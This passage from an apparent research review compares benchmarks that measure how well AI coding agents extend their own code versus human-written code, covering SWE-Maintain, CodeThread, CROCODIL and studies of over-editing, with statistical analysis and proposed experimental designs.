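The score may fall during a self-maintenance run because the later tasks are harder regardless of the starting code, because the agent is building on features it has already broken, or because the existing code works but is hard to change. For example, if the receipt program's owner asks the agent to support a second currency and then to forecast next year's spending, the forecast may fail for any of these reasons.

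In SlopCodeBench, the three causes are impossible to separate. The core solve rate excludes tests from earlier checkpoints, so old tests that still fail cannot lower it directly, but a new feature may depend on a broken one. A later checkpoint can also be harder however well the agent wrote the first version. For example, searching code by its structure is harder than searching for text. To measure how much the old code contributes, an evaluator would have to set the same task on different starting code. SWE-Maintain and CodeThread do this with code that people wrote.

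The separate runs in SWE-Milestone partly explain why scores drop in the continuous run. Scores on separate milestones were high in all seven projects, so the later milestones are not too hard in themselves. Most of the drop comes from something that builds up during the continuous run. As the run goes on, a growing share of the failures are tests that were already failing or could no longer run. Deng and colleagues also find that cumulative recall keeps rising almost linearly, while precision levels off. In *EvoClaw*, a shorter account of the work, Deng and Chen conclude that agents remain fairly good at adding features but cause regressions faster than they repair them.

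That suggests broken code is the larger cause, since agents that could no longer work with the existing code would presumably add fewer features too. But an agent may break old behaviour because the code is hard to change safely, so the two causes are hard to separate. Besides its starting code, the continuous run also differs from the separate runs in carrying the compressed history of a long session, which may cause some of the drop.

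### Why a steady score is not enough

Code can pass every test and still be idiosyncratic, like the refund marker that model A packed into a number. An evaluator can compute erosion and verbosity without a second maintainer, but that also means they don't measure how well one would understand the code. Erosion is better at detecting code that is tedious for everybody than code that only its author understands. Model A's packed number needs a line or two of arithmetic and no branches, so it would add nothing to erosion and probably nothing to verbosity. The main function from forge scores terribly, although a stranger could follow its seven repeated pairs of branches without much trouble.

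Erosion also does not predict how well the agent that wrote the code will do next. Orlanski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.018 between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint, which is practically no relationship. Erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. Program length was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. The correlation between erosion and pass rate stayed weak when they tried cutoffs of 8 and 12 and different weights for function length.

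Static measures can also contradict each other. Chen and colleagues compared agents' solutions with the developers' solutions on problems that the agents had solved. Of the 20 models, 15 scored better than the developers on Pylint, a program that checks coding conventions, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, a formula that takes complexity into account. The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a failure to invest in structure, but a reviewer who likes small changes could see it as restraint. To settle the disagreement, someone who wrote neither version would have to try to extend both.

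## Comparing the agent's own code with human code as a starting point

Finding a newcomer to extend both versions is expensive. A cheaper experiment keeps the same maintainer and changes only the starting code. The evaluator gives one agent the same follow-on task in two separate sessions, with the same model, harness, instruction and hidden tests. One session starts from code containing the project developers' changes for earlier tasks, and the other starts from code containing the agent's own changes for those tasks.

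With the receipt program, model A would add the second currency once to its own version and once to a version that a person wrote from the same description. If currency conversion is simply hard, model A will struggle both times, and the difficulty cancels out. Only the tasks with different outcomes affect the result:

difference = (tasks solved only from the agent's code − tasks solved only from human code) ÷ all pairs

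Suppose model A attempts 100 follow-on tasks, starting from both its own code and human code. It solves 8 tasks only from its own code and 12 only from human code. Its success rate is therefore 4 percentage points lower when it starts from its own code, regardless of how many of the other 80 tasks it solves from both.

Because model A is the only maintainer, the difference combines model A's own-code advantage with how much easier or harder its code is for maintainers in general, and this design cannot separate the two. If model A scores the same on both versions, its code may be as good as the person's. It may also be that model A's code lowers every maintainer's score by five points, and model A gains five points back because the code follows its own habits. Model B would then score lower on it than on the person's code. A loss is stronger evidence than a tie, since it means the code is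 a poor starting point even for model A. Even then, the code may be harder for model A than for another maintainer if model A repeats its own oversights.

### Replaying a project's history twice

SWE-Maintain, the benchmark that Pan and colleagues built for this comparison, has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode consists of three tasks, which are changes from a project's history in their original order. The repositories and changes are small: the median repository has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines in one file. For 192 of the 300 tasks, the hidden tests come from the developers. Pan and colleagues wrote the tests for the other 108 from the instruction alone, without looking at the developers' solution.

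An old test can fail after a later task because the developers changed that behaviour on purpose, in which case a correct solution would fail it too. To rule this out, Pan and colleagues replay the developers' three patches in order and, after each one, run the tests from every task so far. They retire a test once a later patch deliberately changes the behaviour it checks, and they discard any episode in which a test fails for another reason. If an old test then fails during the evaluation, the cause must be something the agent wrote or left out.

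Both runs of the first task start from identical code. The second and third tasks start either from the developers' patches for the preceding tasks or from the agent's own changes, including any incorrect ones. Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, among them Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tests produced 1,996 pairs of runs on later tasks.

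The agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code instead of human code (95% interval −7.2 to −4.1). All ten combinations of system and model did worse, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. The loss averaged 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third, when the starting code contained two of the agent's changes instead of one. If success also requires every earlier test to pass, the rate falls 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. No combination completed more than 24% of its episodes with everything still working.

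Pan and colleagues ran each task only once from each starting point, so some of this could be luck. On the first task, both sets of runs started from identical code, so any difference between them had to come from chance. The runs that would go on to use the agent's own code did 1.8 points better (0.0 to +3.7), which shows that chance alone can produce a difference of nearly two points. The later losses are much larger and go the other way, so luck is a poor explanation for them.

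### Failures already in the starting code

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own starting code already failed at least one test of an earlier task. Pan and colleagues sorted these inherited failures by cause. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the feature was missing. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 26% involved missing names or functions that took different arguments from the ones the tests used, so some of these agents may have written the right functionality under a different name.

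From these starting points, only 1.9% of tasks ended with all accumulated tests passing, compared with 23.7% from the developers' code. The scoring causes part of that gap, because an old failure counts against the agent until someone repairs it, even though nobody had told the agent about it. Scoring only the new task is fairer, and by that measure the agents still solved 7.6 percentage points fewer tasks than when they started from the developers' code. The difference was 4.4 points where the only failures were wrong results, so mismatched names don't fully explain it.

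The lost line endings show how an old failure spreads, because the agent followed whatever code it started from. When it continued from its own code, it repeated its line-splitting mistake. The developers had wrapped the string in an object that behaves like an open file, which let the library's existing parser read it with the line endings intact. When the agent started the next task from their code, it used this wrapper and passed.

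The 68% also reflects how weak these agents were. The best combination solved 53% of the first tasks, and the worst solved 11% in one of its two sets of runs. A stronger model would leave fewer failures behind, so its loss should be smaller. The agents also could not run the hidden tests of earlier tasks. If a team adds each task's tests to its repository, as Pan and colleagues recommend, the next agent has a chance to notice failures left by earlier tasks.

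In the remaining 647 pairs, the agent's code passed every earlier test, and the loss nearly disappeared. An agent might have had an advantage if its earlier change already did some of the next task's work, so Pan and colleagues ran the new tests before the agent began. They removed 10 tasks that were already solved and 18 that they could not check. In the 619 pairs left, the agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code than from the developers' code (−0.5 to +6.1), counting both new and earlier tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code that keeps earlier tests passing is as good a starting point as the developers' code, and that any disadvantage is at most half a point.

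The half-point limit is too tight, and it applies only to the combined score. On the new task alone, the agents did 1.1 points worse, and the interval (−3.8 to +1.6) includes a loss of almost four points. A chance shift like the one on the first task could also hide a small disadvantage. These tasks were easier too: the agents succeeded on 54.3% of them from the developers' code, against 23.7% where their own code had inherited failures. The result therefore holds where the agent had already done well, but it may not hold for code the agent wrote while struggling.

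Still, inherited failures account for most of the lost new tasks. When the two groups are weighted by size, about nine-tenths of the losses come from starting points that already failed a test.

The scheduling library with the incomplete Python 3 fix belongs to the other tenth. The gap in the fix surfaced in a task to let "sun" end a range of weekdays, when 8 of the task's 10 tests crashed on the missing names. Pan and colleagues attribute the crash to code from later commits, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that episodes omit the commits between the selected tasks. Whatever the cause, no inherited test failure pointed to the crash beforehand.

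Cases like this were not typical. Among the 619 pairs, 36 tasks succeeded only from the developers' code and 53 only from the agent's. Pan and colleagues found no feature of the agent's earlier change that predicted which tasks would succeed only from the developers' code. The features they tested included the change's size, its complexity and how much the files it edited differed from those the developers edited. Success only from the agent's code was more common when the agent's earlier change had touched functions the next task needed, and when its code was simpler than the developers'. These findings are tentative because there were so few cases.

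Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *CHAINSWE*, made a similar comparison with 304 bug fixes, grouped into 100 chains of fixes to overlapping code. Seven models solved 58.9% of the bugs on average when they started from the developers' earlier fixes, but 36.5% when they started from their own. In the simplest configuration, results on the first bug of a chain were similar under the two conditions, at 58.6% and 57.1%. When models built on their own fixes in that configuration, 48% of their failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same model had solved from the developers' code. Among those failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to one file, the earlier patch had done too little about nine times as often as too much.

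The 22-point gap is larger than the 14-point gap in SWE-Maintain, but two choices probably inflate it. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had solved more than half of the bugs when starting from the developers' code. The runs from the developers' code also had the tests for earlier bugs in the repository, where the agent could read and run them. Jin and colleagues do not separate starting code that passes earlier tests from code that fails them, so their result cannot show whether the agent's code is harder to build on even when it works.

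### Rewriting functions that people wrote

Patel and colleagues try to exclude inherited test failures before the follow-on task begins. Their method, CodeThread, takes a task from an existing benchmark and constructs another task to come before it.

1. They delete the bodies of the functions that the benchmark task targets and leave the names and parameters.
2. A language model reads the original code and describes each missing function, including its results, its errors, its edge cases and the steps to implement it.
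3. The agent fills in the functions from this description.
4. Patel and colleagues keep the agent's version only if it passes every pass-to-pass test and still fails every fail-to-pass test.
5. The agent attempts the original benchmark task twice, once from the human functions (HA) and once from its own (AA).

The first condition in the fourth step excludes code that is visibly broken. The second excludes code that already contains the solution to the follow-on task. In AA, the same model fills in the functions and then does the follow-on task, so this is self-maintenance, not a handoff between agents.

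Patel and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 in the same harness, once per condition. The benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual consist of bug fixes, SWE-bench Pro of longer changes that often span several files, and FeatBench of new features. The table gives the AA resolve rate minus the HA resolve rate, in percentage points, for tasks on which all four models' code passed the filter. The task counts in the first three rows are derived from the published percentages.

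| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse starting from their own code than from human code in 12 of the 16 cells, by up to 13.1 points. They did better in three cells and the same in one. The second and fourth rows are weak evidence because a single task accounts for 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.2 points on FeatBench. The differences between models are clearer. Over all 406 shared tasks, GLM solved 39 fewer when starting from its own code, Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer, and GPT-5's gains and losses cancelled out.

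An abstract of an earlier version, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, described the losses as consistent. The later paper says that agents more often do worse, which fits the table better.

Patel and colleagues also give results for every task on which a given model's code passed the filter. Across about 2,560 pairs, the agents solved 1,362 tasks from human code and 1,231 from their own, a difference of −5.1 percentage points. The outcomes differed in 454 pairs, of which 292 (64.3%) favoured human code and 162 favoured the agent's own. If the starting code made no difference, the split should be close to even. The pairs are not fully independent because the same tasks recur for several models, but a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

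### Changed input checks and error handling

To find out what separated the 292 cases from the 162, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data. The regression estimated how each of several features shifted the odds that the human starting code won. The features included four static measures of size and complexity, how much the agent's two follow-on patches overlapped in the files and functions they edited, and how hard the task was for the other models.

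The remaining feature was what Patel and colleagues call behavioural drift, a change by the agent in how a function checks its input or handles errors. A language model compared the human functions with the agent's and recorded whether such changes had occurred. For example, the agent might add a check that makes the function stop early, substitute a default for a missing value without notifying the caller, or raise a different error.

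In one C program for managing a server cluster, the human-written function returned zero when a step failed, so its caller could react. The agent's version printed the error and continued if the message contained certain words. In a web application, the agent added a property that disabled an option, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. During the follow-on task, the agent gave a new option the same property, and all nine tests failed. Neither the C function nor the first use of the property had caused an earlier test to fail.

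Drift of this kind multiplied the odds that human code would win by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). If human code won 60 of every 100 differing cases without drift, it would win about 73 of every 100 with drift. Human code also won more often when the agent's follow-on patch was longer on its own code than on human code, but a longer patch may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. The features together explained only a small part of the variation.

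None of the static measures of the starting code had a detectable effect. Their odds ratios lay between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no effect. But the intervals are wide: the one for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* supports the null result. Over ten runs of each task, agents passed 91.3% of the tests on the cleaner repositories and 92.1% on the messier ones, though they used 7 to 8% fewer tokens on the cleaner code. Three of the six pairs of repositories were private, so the model could not have seen them in training. Both authors work for SonarSource, which makes the analyser used to define cleanliness, so the company would presumably have preferred a difference in the pass rate.

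To check whether drift caused particular failures, which an association can't show, Patel and colleagues had a language model look for links between code differences and failed tests. They used the 262 cases in which human code was the better starting point and the agent's functions differed from the human ones in more than style. The difference remained unchanged after the follow-on task in 225 cases, but the model connected it to the failure in only 54 of the 262 (20.6%). It judged 195 failures to be unrelated.

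The 20.6% probably understates the importance of drift, because some of the 292 losses would have happened by chance. If the 162 tasks that went the other way indicate how many losses chance would produce, about 130 losses need an explanation, and 54 is two-fifths of them. This rough estimate may be too high, because some of the 162 may reflect real advantages of the agent's code. Patel and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's labels for drift by hand and agreed with 48 on whether input or error handling was involved, but they report no such check of its judgements about cause.

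It is also debatable whether drift is the agent's fault, because the agent saw only another model's description of the original functions. In one case, the human function rejected a call with two lists, the agent's version accepted it, and a later test expected the rejection. If the description left out that rule, the agent could not have known it. Agents often have to guess unstated rules in practice too, but the human code in this comparison already had the behaviour that the later tests expected.

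### Why the two studies disagree

SWE-Maintain shows no clear loss from starting with the agent's code instead of human code, once the agent's code passes the earlier tests. CodeThread shows a loss even though its filter keeps only passing code. For each paper, the table counts the tasks that succeeded from only one of the two starting points. In SWE-Maintain, success includes passing the earlier tests.

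| Comparison | Pairs | Only from human code | Only from the agent's code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Maintain, all later tasks | 1,996 | 346 | 66 | −14.0 |
| SWE-Maintain, code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 308 | 13 | −21.9 |
| SWE-Maintain, code passes and task not already solved | 619 | 36 | 53 | +2.7 |
| CodeThread, all pairs | about 2,560 | 292 | 162 | −5.1 |

Both studies ran each condition only once, so chance can explain part of the difference between +2.7 and −5.1, but not all of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran the same agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That is enough to discount most individual cells in Patel and colleagues' results. Their pooled loss is more reliable, with an interval of about −6.7 to −3.5 if the pairs were independent.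 That interval doesn't overlap SWE-Maintain's interval for the combined score, although it just touches the one for the new task alone.

Gaps in test coverage explain more of the loss. Code that passes its tests may still be wrong in ways the tests don't check, as with the 54 failures linked to drift. These resemble inherited test failures, except that nobody had written a test to catch them. Without them, CodeThread's loss would shrink from 5.1 points to about 3.0.

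The tests can also be too narrow, rejecting working code that differs from the developers'. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 failures by its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified, which attributed 59.4% of them to flawed tests. If a test requires the exact error that the developers' function raised, an agent starting from that function has an advantage.

SWE-Maintain's tests also have gaps, but these may affect its follow-on tasks less often. In CodeThread, the agent always returns to the functions it has just rewritten, whereas 78 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain change no file that an earlier developer patch had changed. If a loss of five points arose only in the other 122 tasks, it would average about three points across all 200. However, Pan and colleagues found that agents gained more from their own code when it overlapped with the next task, which is the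 opposite of what this explanation predicts.

The filters push the two results further apart. CodeThread rejects the agent's version if it passes even one fail-to-pass test, so any head start the agent's code has over the human version isn't counted. SWE-Maintain removes a task only if the agent's code had already solved it completely, so partial head starts stay in the comparison. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may introduce bias but say it keeps a large majority of tasks. Their counts suggest it keeps about half, with 704 of 1,377 suitable tasks remaining for GLM and 754 for MiniMax.

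Human code may also have an advantage because the models saw it in training. Patel and colleagues used four well-known benchmarks built on public projects. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three of them for signs of memorisation before it reported scores for Opus 4.7. An agent that remembers the original function, or even the fix, benefits less from that memory when its own version replaces the function.

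Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come close to testing this. They had an agent rewrite the code around each bug in SWE-bench Verified so that it looked different but did the same thing, and they applied the same two conditions as CodeThread's filter. Three models scored 1.2, 2.2 and 2.8 points lower after the rewriting. Patel and colleagues' pooled loss on the same benchmark is 3.1 points, so replacing familiar code could alone account for much of it.

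The rewritten code may have been worse as well as unfamiliar, which would weaken this argument. To check whether their changes made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after its release, combining the rewriting with changes to names, file layout and the problem statement. The model solved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the changes, although the same combination had lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.2 points. This favours unfamiliarity over worse code as the explanation for that drop, but 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks.

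Pan and colleagues argue that familiarity can't matter much, because if it did, human code would also have had an advantage where the agent's code passed its tests. That may be true of their repositories, which include small projects with as few as 100 GitHub stars, but it doesn't carry over to heavily used benchmarks.

The remaining differences between CodeThread and SWE-Maintain are in the models and tasks. GPT-5's overall score on CodeThread's shared tasks did not drop when it built on agent code, and one of SWE-Maintain's two models is a later GPT. CodeThread's average drop was 4.1 points on bug fixes and 8.2 on refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. SWE-Maintain leaves out pure refactoring, and its patches are much smaller than those in SWE-bench Pro, where the largest drop occurred. Building on agent code could therefore lower scores only on larger changes.

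Untested defects, the filter and familiarity could together account for most of the loss in CodeThread. The estimates come from different models and tasks, so subtracting one from another doesn't give an exact remainder. Both studies are consistent with a loss of a point or two from code that works but is harder to extend, and also with no such loss. Neither study supports a large one, except perhaps for GLM on the multi-file tasks.

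### A run that would decide

The cleanest test would add a second human version to CodeThread. A programmer who has never seen the original functions would write them from the same description the agent received. The agent would then attempt each follow-on task starting separately from the original functions, the programmer's and its own. The programmer's code would be as unfamiliar to the model as the agent's code, and the programmer would have had to guess the same unstated rules. CodeThread removes between three and four functions per task on average, so covering a few hundred tasks would be expensive but possible.

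Before the follow-on task, the evaluator would run all three versions on many extra inputs and record where their behaviour differs from the original. The evaluator would label any version with a head start but keep it in the comparison. Each condition would need several runs, and enough tasks to detect a difference of two or three points. Two separate batches of runs would start from the same original code, to measure how much results differ by chance. The models should include some from each study.

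If the agent does equally badly from both new versions, the original code's advantage comes from familiarity or from tests that fit it closely. If the agent's version leads to worse results than the programmer's only where it behaves differently from the original, the cause is undetected defects, which better tests would catch. If it also leads to worse results where the behaviour matches, the agent's code is harder to build on even when it works. A second model could then start from the same versions, to test whether the agent is better or worse than another model at extending the agent's code.

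## Handing the code to a different model

Once a second model takes over, differences in maintenance skill no longer cancel out, so a low score for model B on model A's programs may only mean that model B is the weaker maintainer. The evaluator also has to test both models on programs that model B wrote, because more tasks on model A's programs won't settle this.

### Four results instead of two

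Suppose models A and B each write a version of the same 100 programs, and each then attempts the same follow-on task on both versions of every program. The resolve rates are as follows.

| Author | Model A maintains | Model B maintains |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% |
| Model B | 66% | 46% |

Model B trails model A by 20 points on both models' code, so it is the weaker maintainer. An evaluator who ran only the first row would see the gap on model A's code and might call that code idiosyncratic. If model B instead resolved 58% on its own programs, the first row would stay the same, but model B would trail by only 8 points on its own code and by 20 on model A's, which would suggest that authorship matters.

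To put a number on this, treat each resolve rate Y as a sum:

Y = overall mean + author effect + maintainer effect + own-code advantage

The author effect is how much easier or harder an author's code is for everyone, and the maintainer effect is how good a maintainer is on everyone's code. The last term, δ, applies only when author and maintainer are the same model. With μ for the overall mean, a for author effects and m for maintainer effects, the four cells are:

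- A on A's code = μ + a(A) + m(A) + δ
- B on B's code = μ + a(B) + m(B) + δ
- A on B's code = μ + a(B) + m(A)
- B on A's code = μ + a(A) + m(B)

Adding the first two and subtracting the last two removes everything except 2δ, so

own-code advantage = ½ × (A on A's code + B on B's code − A on B's code − B on A's code)

For the table above, this gives ½ × (70 + 46 − 66 − 50) = 0. If the last cell were 58% instead of 46%, it would give 6 points.

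The estimate is an average over the two models. An estimate of 6 points could mean that each model has an advantage of 6, or that model A has 12 and model B has none. Adding a third maintainer lets the evaluator calculate each model's advantage separately. To get model A's, the evaluator measures how much better model A does on its own code than on model B's, then subtracts how much better the third maintainer does on model A's code than on model B's. The third maintainer doesn't have to write any programs, so it could be a person.

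The formula assumes that an easier program raises every maintainer's resolve rate by the same number of points. This assumption fails near the ends of the scale, since a model that resolves almost nothing has little room to do worse on another model's code. The formula also assumes that all four cells cover the same tasks, which is hard to arrange.

### Five models editing one another's functions

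*CROCODIL*, a study by Zhong and colleagues, tests every pairing of writer and editor among five models. They are Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3.5 35B A3B, GPT-OSS 20B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3.1 32B. Each model wrote its own versions of functions from public projects in the programming language Rust, and every model then edited every version.

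The functions come from merged pull requests, and each is 20 to 200 lines long both before and after the developers' change. Zhong and colleagues began with 8,235 functions and found tests that run the relevant code for 2,458 of them. On average, these tests execute 88% of the lines in the developers' updated function.

Each model wrote its version of a function without seeing the developers' original. It received the function's signature (its name, inputs and output), its callers, the functions it calls, and a plain-language description. Many drafts failed to compile or failed the tests, so each model had up to six rounds of repair, or up to two for Haiku 4.5 to save money. In each round, one copy of the model read the failing draft, the error log and the developers' function, and wrote a repair plan in prose. Another copy, which never saw the developers' function, carried out the plan.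 Using two copies was meant to correct the draft's behaviour without passing on the developers' style.

Zhong and colleagues then applied three filters. They discarded any version whose text overlapped the original by more than half, because the model might have memorized the original during training. They also discarded versions that already passed all the tests for the coming change, and tasks whose surrounding material was too long for the model that wrote the descriptions.

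The overlap filter is sensible, but it removed between 23% and 36% of each model's working functions, and these were the ones most like ordinary human code. The remaining functions are probably more distinctive than the code a team would receive, which would likely exaggerate any trouble that models have with one another's style.

For the edit, a model received the function, its new signature, a description of the pull request and the rest of the developers' change. It then wrote out the whole function again without being able to run anything.

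### Models change their own code less

The main measurement is the size of the edit. Zhong and colleagues put both versions through a standard formatter, removed comments and blank lines, and computed the Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Some tasks need much bigger edits than others, so they rescaled each task across the five editors:

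normalised distance = (this editor's distance − smallest distance) ÷ (largest distance − smallest distance)

The smallest edit on a task scores 0 and the largest scores 1. The averages are below, with each model's result on its own code in bold.

| Author | Olmo3 7B edits | GPT-OSS edits | Olmo3.1 32B edits | Qwen3.5 edits | Haiku 4.5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B | **0.60** | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
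| GPT-OSS | 0.66 | **0.30** | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.59 | 0.38 | **0.25** | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.24** | 0.28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.32** |

Pairing each of the four open-weight models with four other authors gives 16 comparisons. In 14 of them, the model changed its own code less than the other author's, and 7 of those differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16. In the other two comparisons, Olmo3 7B made smaller edits to code by Olmo3.1 32B and Haiku 4.5 than to its own. In one typical case, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable in Qwen3.5's function from "tmp_dir" to "td" without being asked.

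Haiku 4.5 doesn't show this pattern. It made its smallest edits to GPT-OSS's code, and that difference would have been significant in a test in the opposite direction. Zhong and colleagues don't explain why. The study includes only one closed model, so we can't tell whether others behave the same way.

All 16 comparisons are within a column, between one author's code and another's, so they still contain the author effect, which the formula removes. For Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, the formula gives ½ × (0.24 + 0.30 − 0.27 − 0.32) = −0.025, meaning that these models made smaller edits to their own code. For Haiku 4.5 and Olmo3 7B, it gives ½ × (0.32 + 0.60 − 0.29 − 0.54) = +0.045, so this pair made larger edits to their own code. This is the only positive estimate among the ten possible pairs, and the average over all ten is about −0.036.

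Correcting for the author matters in some cases. The most significant of the 16 comparisons is between GPT-OSS's edits to its own code and its edits to Haiku 4.5's code, which differ by 0.09. But Haiku 4.5's edits to the two models' code also differ, by 0.05 in the same direction. After the correction, the estimate for this pair is only −0.02.

Even the corrected numbers are approximate, because each row covers only the functions that the model that wrote the code managed to write, from 68 tasks for Olmo3 7B to 549 for Qwen3.5. Olmo3 7B changed an average of 291 characters in its own code and 413 in Qwen3.5's, but the functions that a small model can write may also be the ones that need small changes.

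The other reason is the rescaling, which makes each editor's score depend on how much the others change. Suppose three editors change 20, 30 and 120 characters. The middle one scores 0.10. If the heaviest editor changes only 70 characters, perhaps because the code is its own, the middle one's score doubles to 0.20 although its edit is the same. Olmo3 7B was usually the heaviest editor. Where it made smaller edits to its own code, the other models' edits to that code would score higher, and the formula would count part of Olmo3 7B's tendency to edit its own code less twice.

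### Smaller edits are not more successful edits

Whether the edit works matters more for evaluating maintainability, and Zhong and colleagues report those results in an appendix. The table gives the percentage of edits that passed every test and the number of tasks each row is based on.

| Author | Tasks | Olmo3 7B edits | GPT-OSS edits | Olmo3.1 32B edits | Qwen3.5 edits | Haiku 4.5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
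| Olmo3 7B | 79 | **24.1** | 59.5 | 38.0 | 60.8 | 67.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 456 | 16.2 | **64.5** | 40.6 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 225 | 20.0 | 67.6 | **42.2** | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 603 | 16.9 | 63.7 | 40.0 | **66.0** | 71.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 518 | 12.4 | 49.0 | 27.6 | 49.6 | **57.1** |

Only two of the five models did best when editing their own code. One of them, Olmo3.1 32B, wrote the code on which Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS also did best, so its result is little evidence that authorship matters. Zhong and colleagues note that models did not consistently do better here on their own code than on another model's, and leave the question to later work.

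All five models did worst on Haiku 4.5's code. Haiku 4.5 beat Qwen3.5 by 7.5 points on that code, but it also won by 5.6 points on Qwen3.5's code. The first lead alone therefore overstates the own-code advantage, which is half the difference between the two leads, or just under one point. Haiku 4.5's functions may be hard for every model, or its row may contain harder tasks, because the overlap filter removed more of its functions than any other model's and simple functions are presumably the most likely to resemble the original.

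Applying the formula to every pair gives the following estimates.

| Pair | Own-code effect on edit size | Own-code effect on pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS | −0.025 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 and Olmo3.1 32B | −0.065 | −0.8 |
| GPT-OSS and Olmo3.1 32B | −0.060 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.5 and Haiku 4.5 | −0.020 | +0.9 |
| GPT-OSS and Haiku 4.5 | −0.020 | +2.6 |
| Olmo3.1 32B and Haiku 4.5 | −0.040 | +1.0 |
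| Olmo3 7B and Qwen3.5 | −0.090 | +6.2 |
| Olmo3 7B and GPT-OSS | −0.075 | +6.4 |
| Olmo3 7B and Olmo3.1 32B | −0.005 | +4.2 |
| Olmo3 7B and Haiku 4.5 | +0.045 | +0.9 |

In the first three rows, the models made smaller edits to their own code but passed slightly less often on it. Over the six pairs without Olmo3 7B, pass rates averaged about half a point higher on a model's own code. The rough range for this difference is −2 to +3 points, treating all the results as independent.

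Only Olmo3 7B has a visible advantage on its own code, up to 6 points in a pair, and that rests on 19 successes in 79 tasks. The advantage can also be explained without style, because Olmo3 7B produced working versions of only 199 of 2,442 functions and so was tested on its own code only for functions it could already handle. Those 79 tasks were not easier than most for the other models, so the author effect cannot account for the difference. Comparing all five models only on functions that all five had written would remove this problem but leave at most 79 tasks.

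### Over-editing when the author never changes

A model that rewrites another model's code may do so because the code is unfamiliar, or it may rewrite any code it is given. Olmo3 7B scored between 0.54 and 0.66 on every model's code, while no other model scored above 0.39 on any model's code. That difference between editors is about eight times the average own-code effect.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured this general habit in *When Models Edit Too Much*, without varying who wrote the code. They took 400 short Python functions with known solutions and damaged each in one or two places, for example by reversing a comparison. The smallest known repair is to undo the damage, which in half of the cases means changing a single token, such as a name or an operator. They counted anything a model changed beyond that repair as over-editing.

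In one function, a one-line correction was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, most of them to check and clean inputs that no test supplied. Across the 20 models given this function, among those that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60 depending on the model. Strong models did not reliably make fewer unnecessary changes. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess changes were over four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

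Zhu and colleagues also examined 530 repairs that passed the tests but made very large edits. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing code. More worryingly, 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. These changes resemble the drift in input checks and error handling that Patel and colleagues linked to later failures, which tests also did not detect.

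So a large edit tends to be harder to review even if it passes. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had made them. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier to review, they chose the one with less excess change 95% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues found that an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced excess changes in all 50 combinations of model and setting. Average excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

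Prompting worked less well for Zhong and colleagues, who tried a stricter prompt on only one model, Olmo3 7B, before training it to make smaller edits. The prompt listed what to leave alone, including variable names and the style of error handling. Edits became slightly smaller on three authors' code and larger on two authors' code, including Olmo3 7B's own. The model's pass rate on its own code fell from 24% to 13%. Its weakness doesn't obviously explain these results, since the short instruction also worked on several small open-weight models. The tasks may matter more, because a developer's pull request often has no obvious smallest solution, as a planted bug does.

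### Crossings at the scale of a repository

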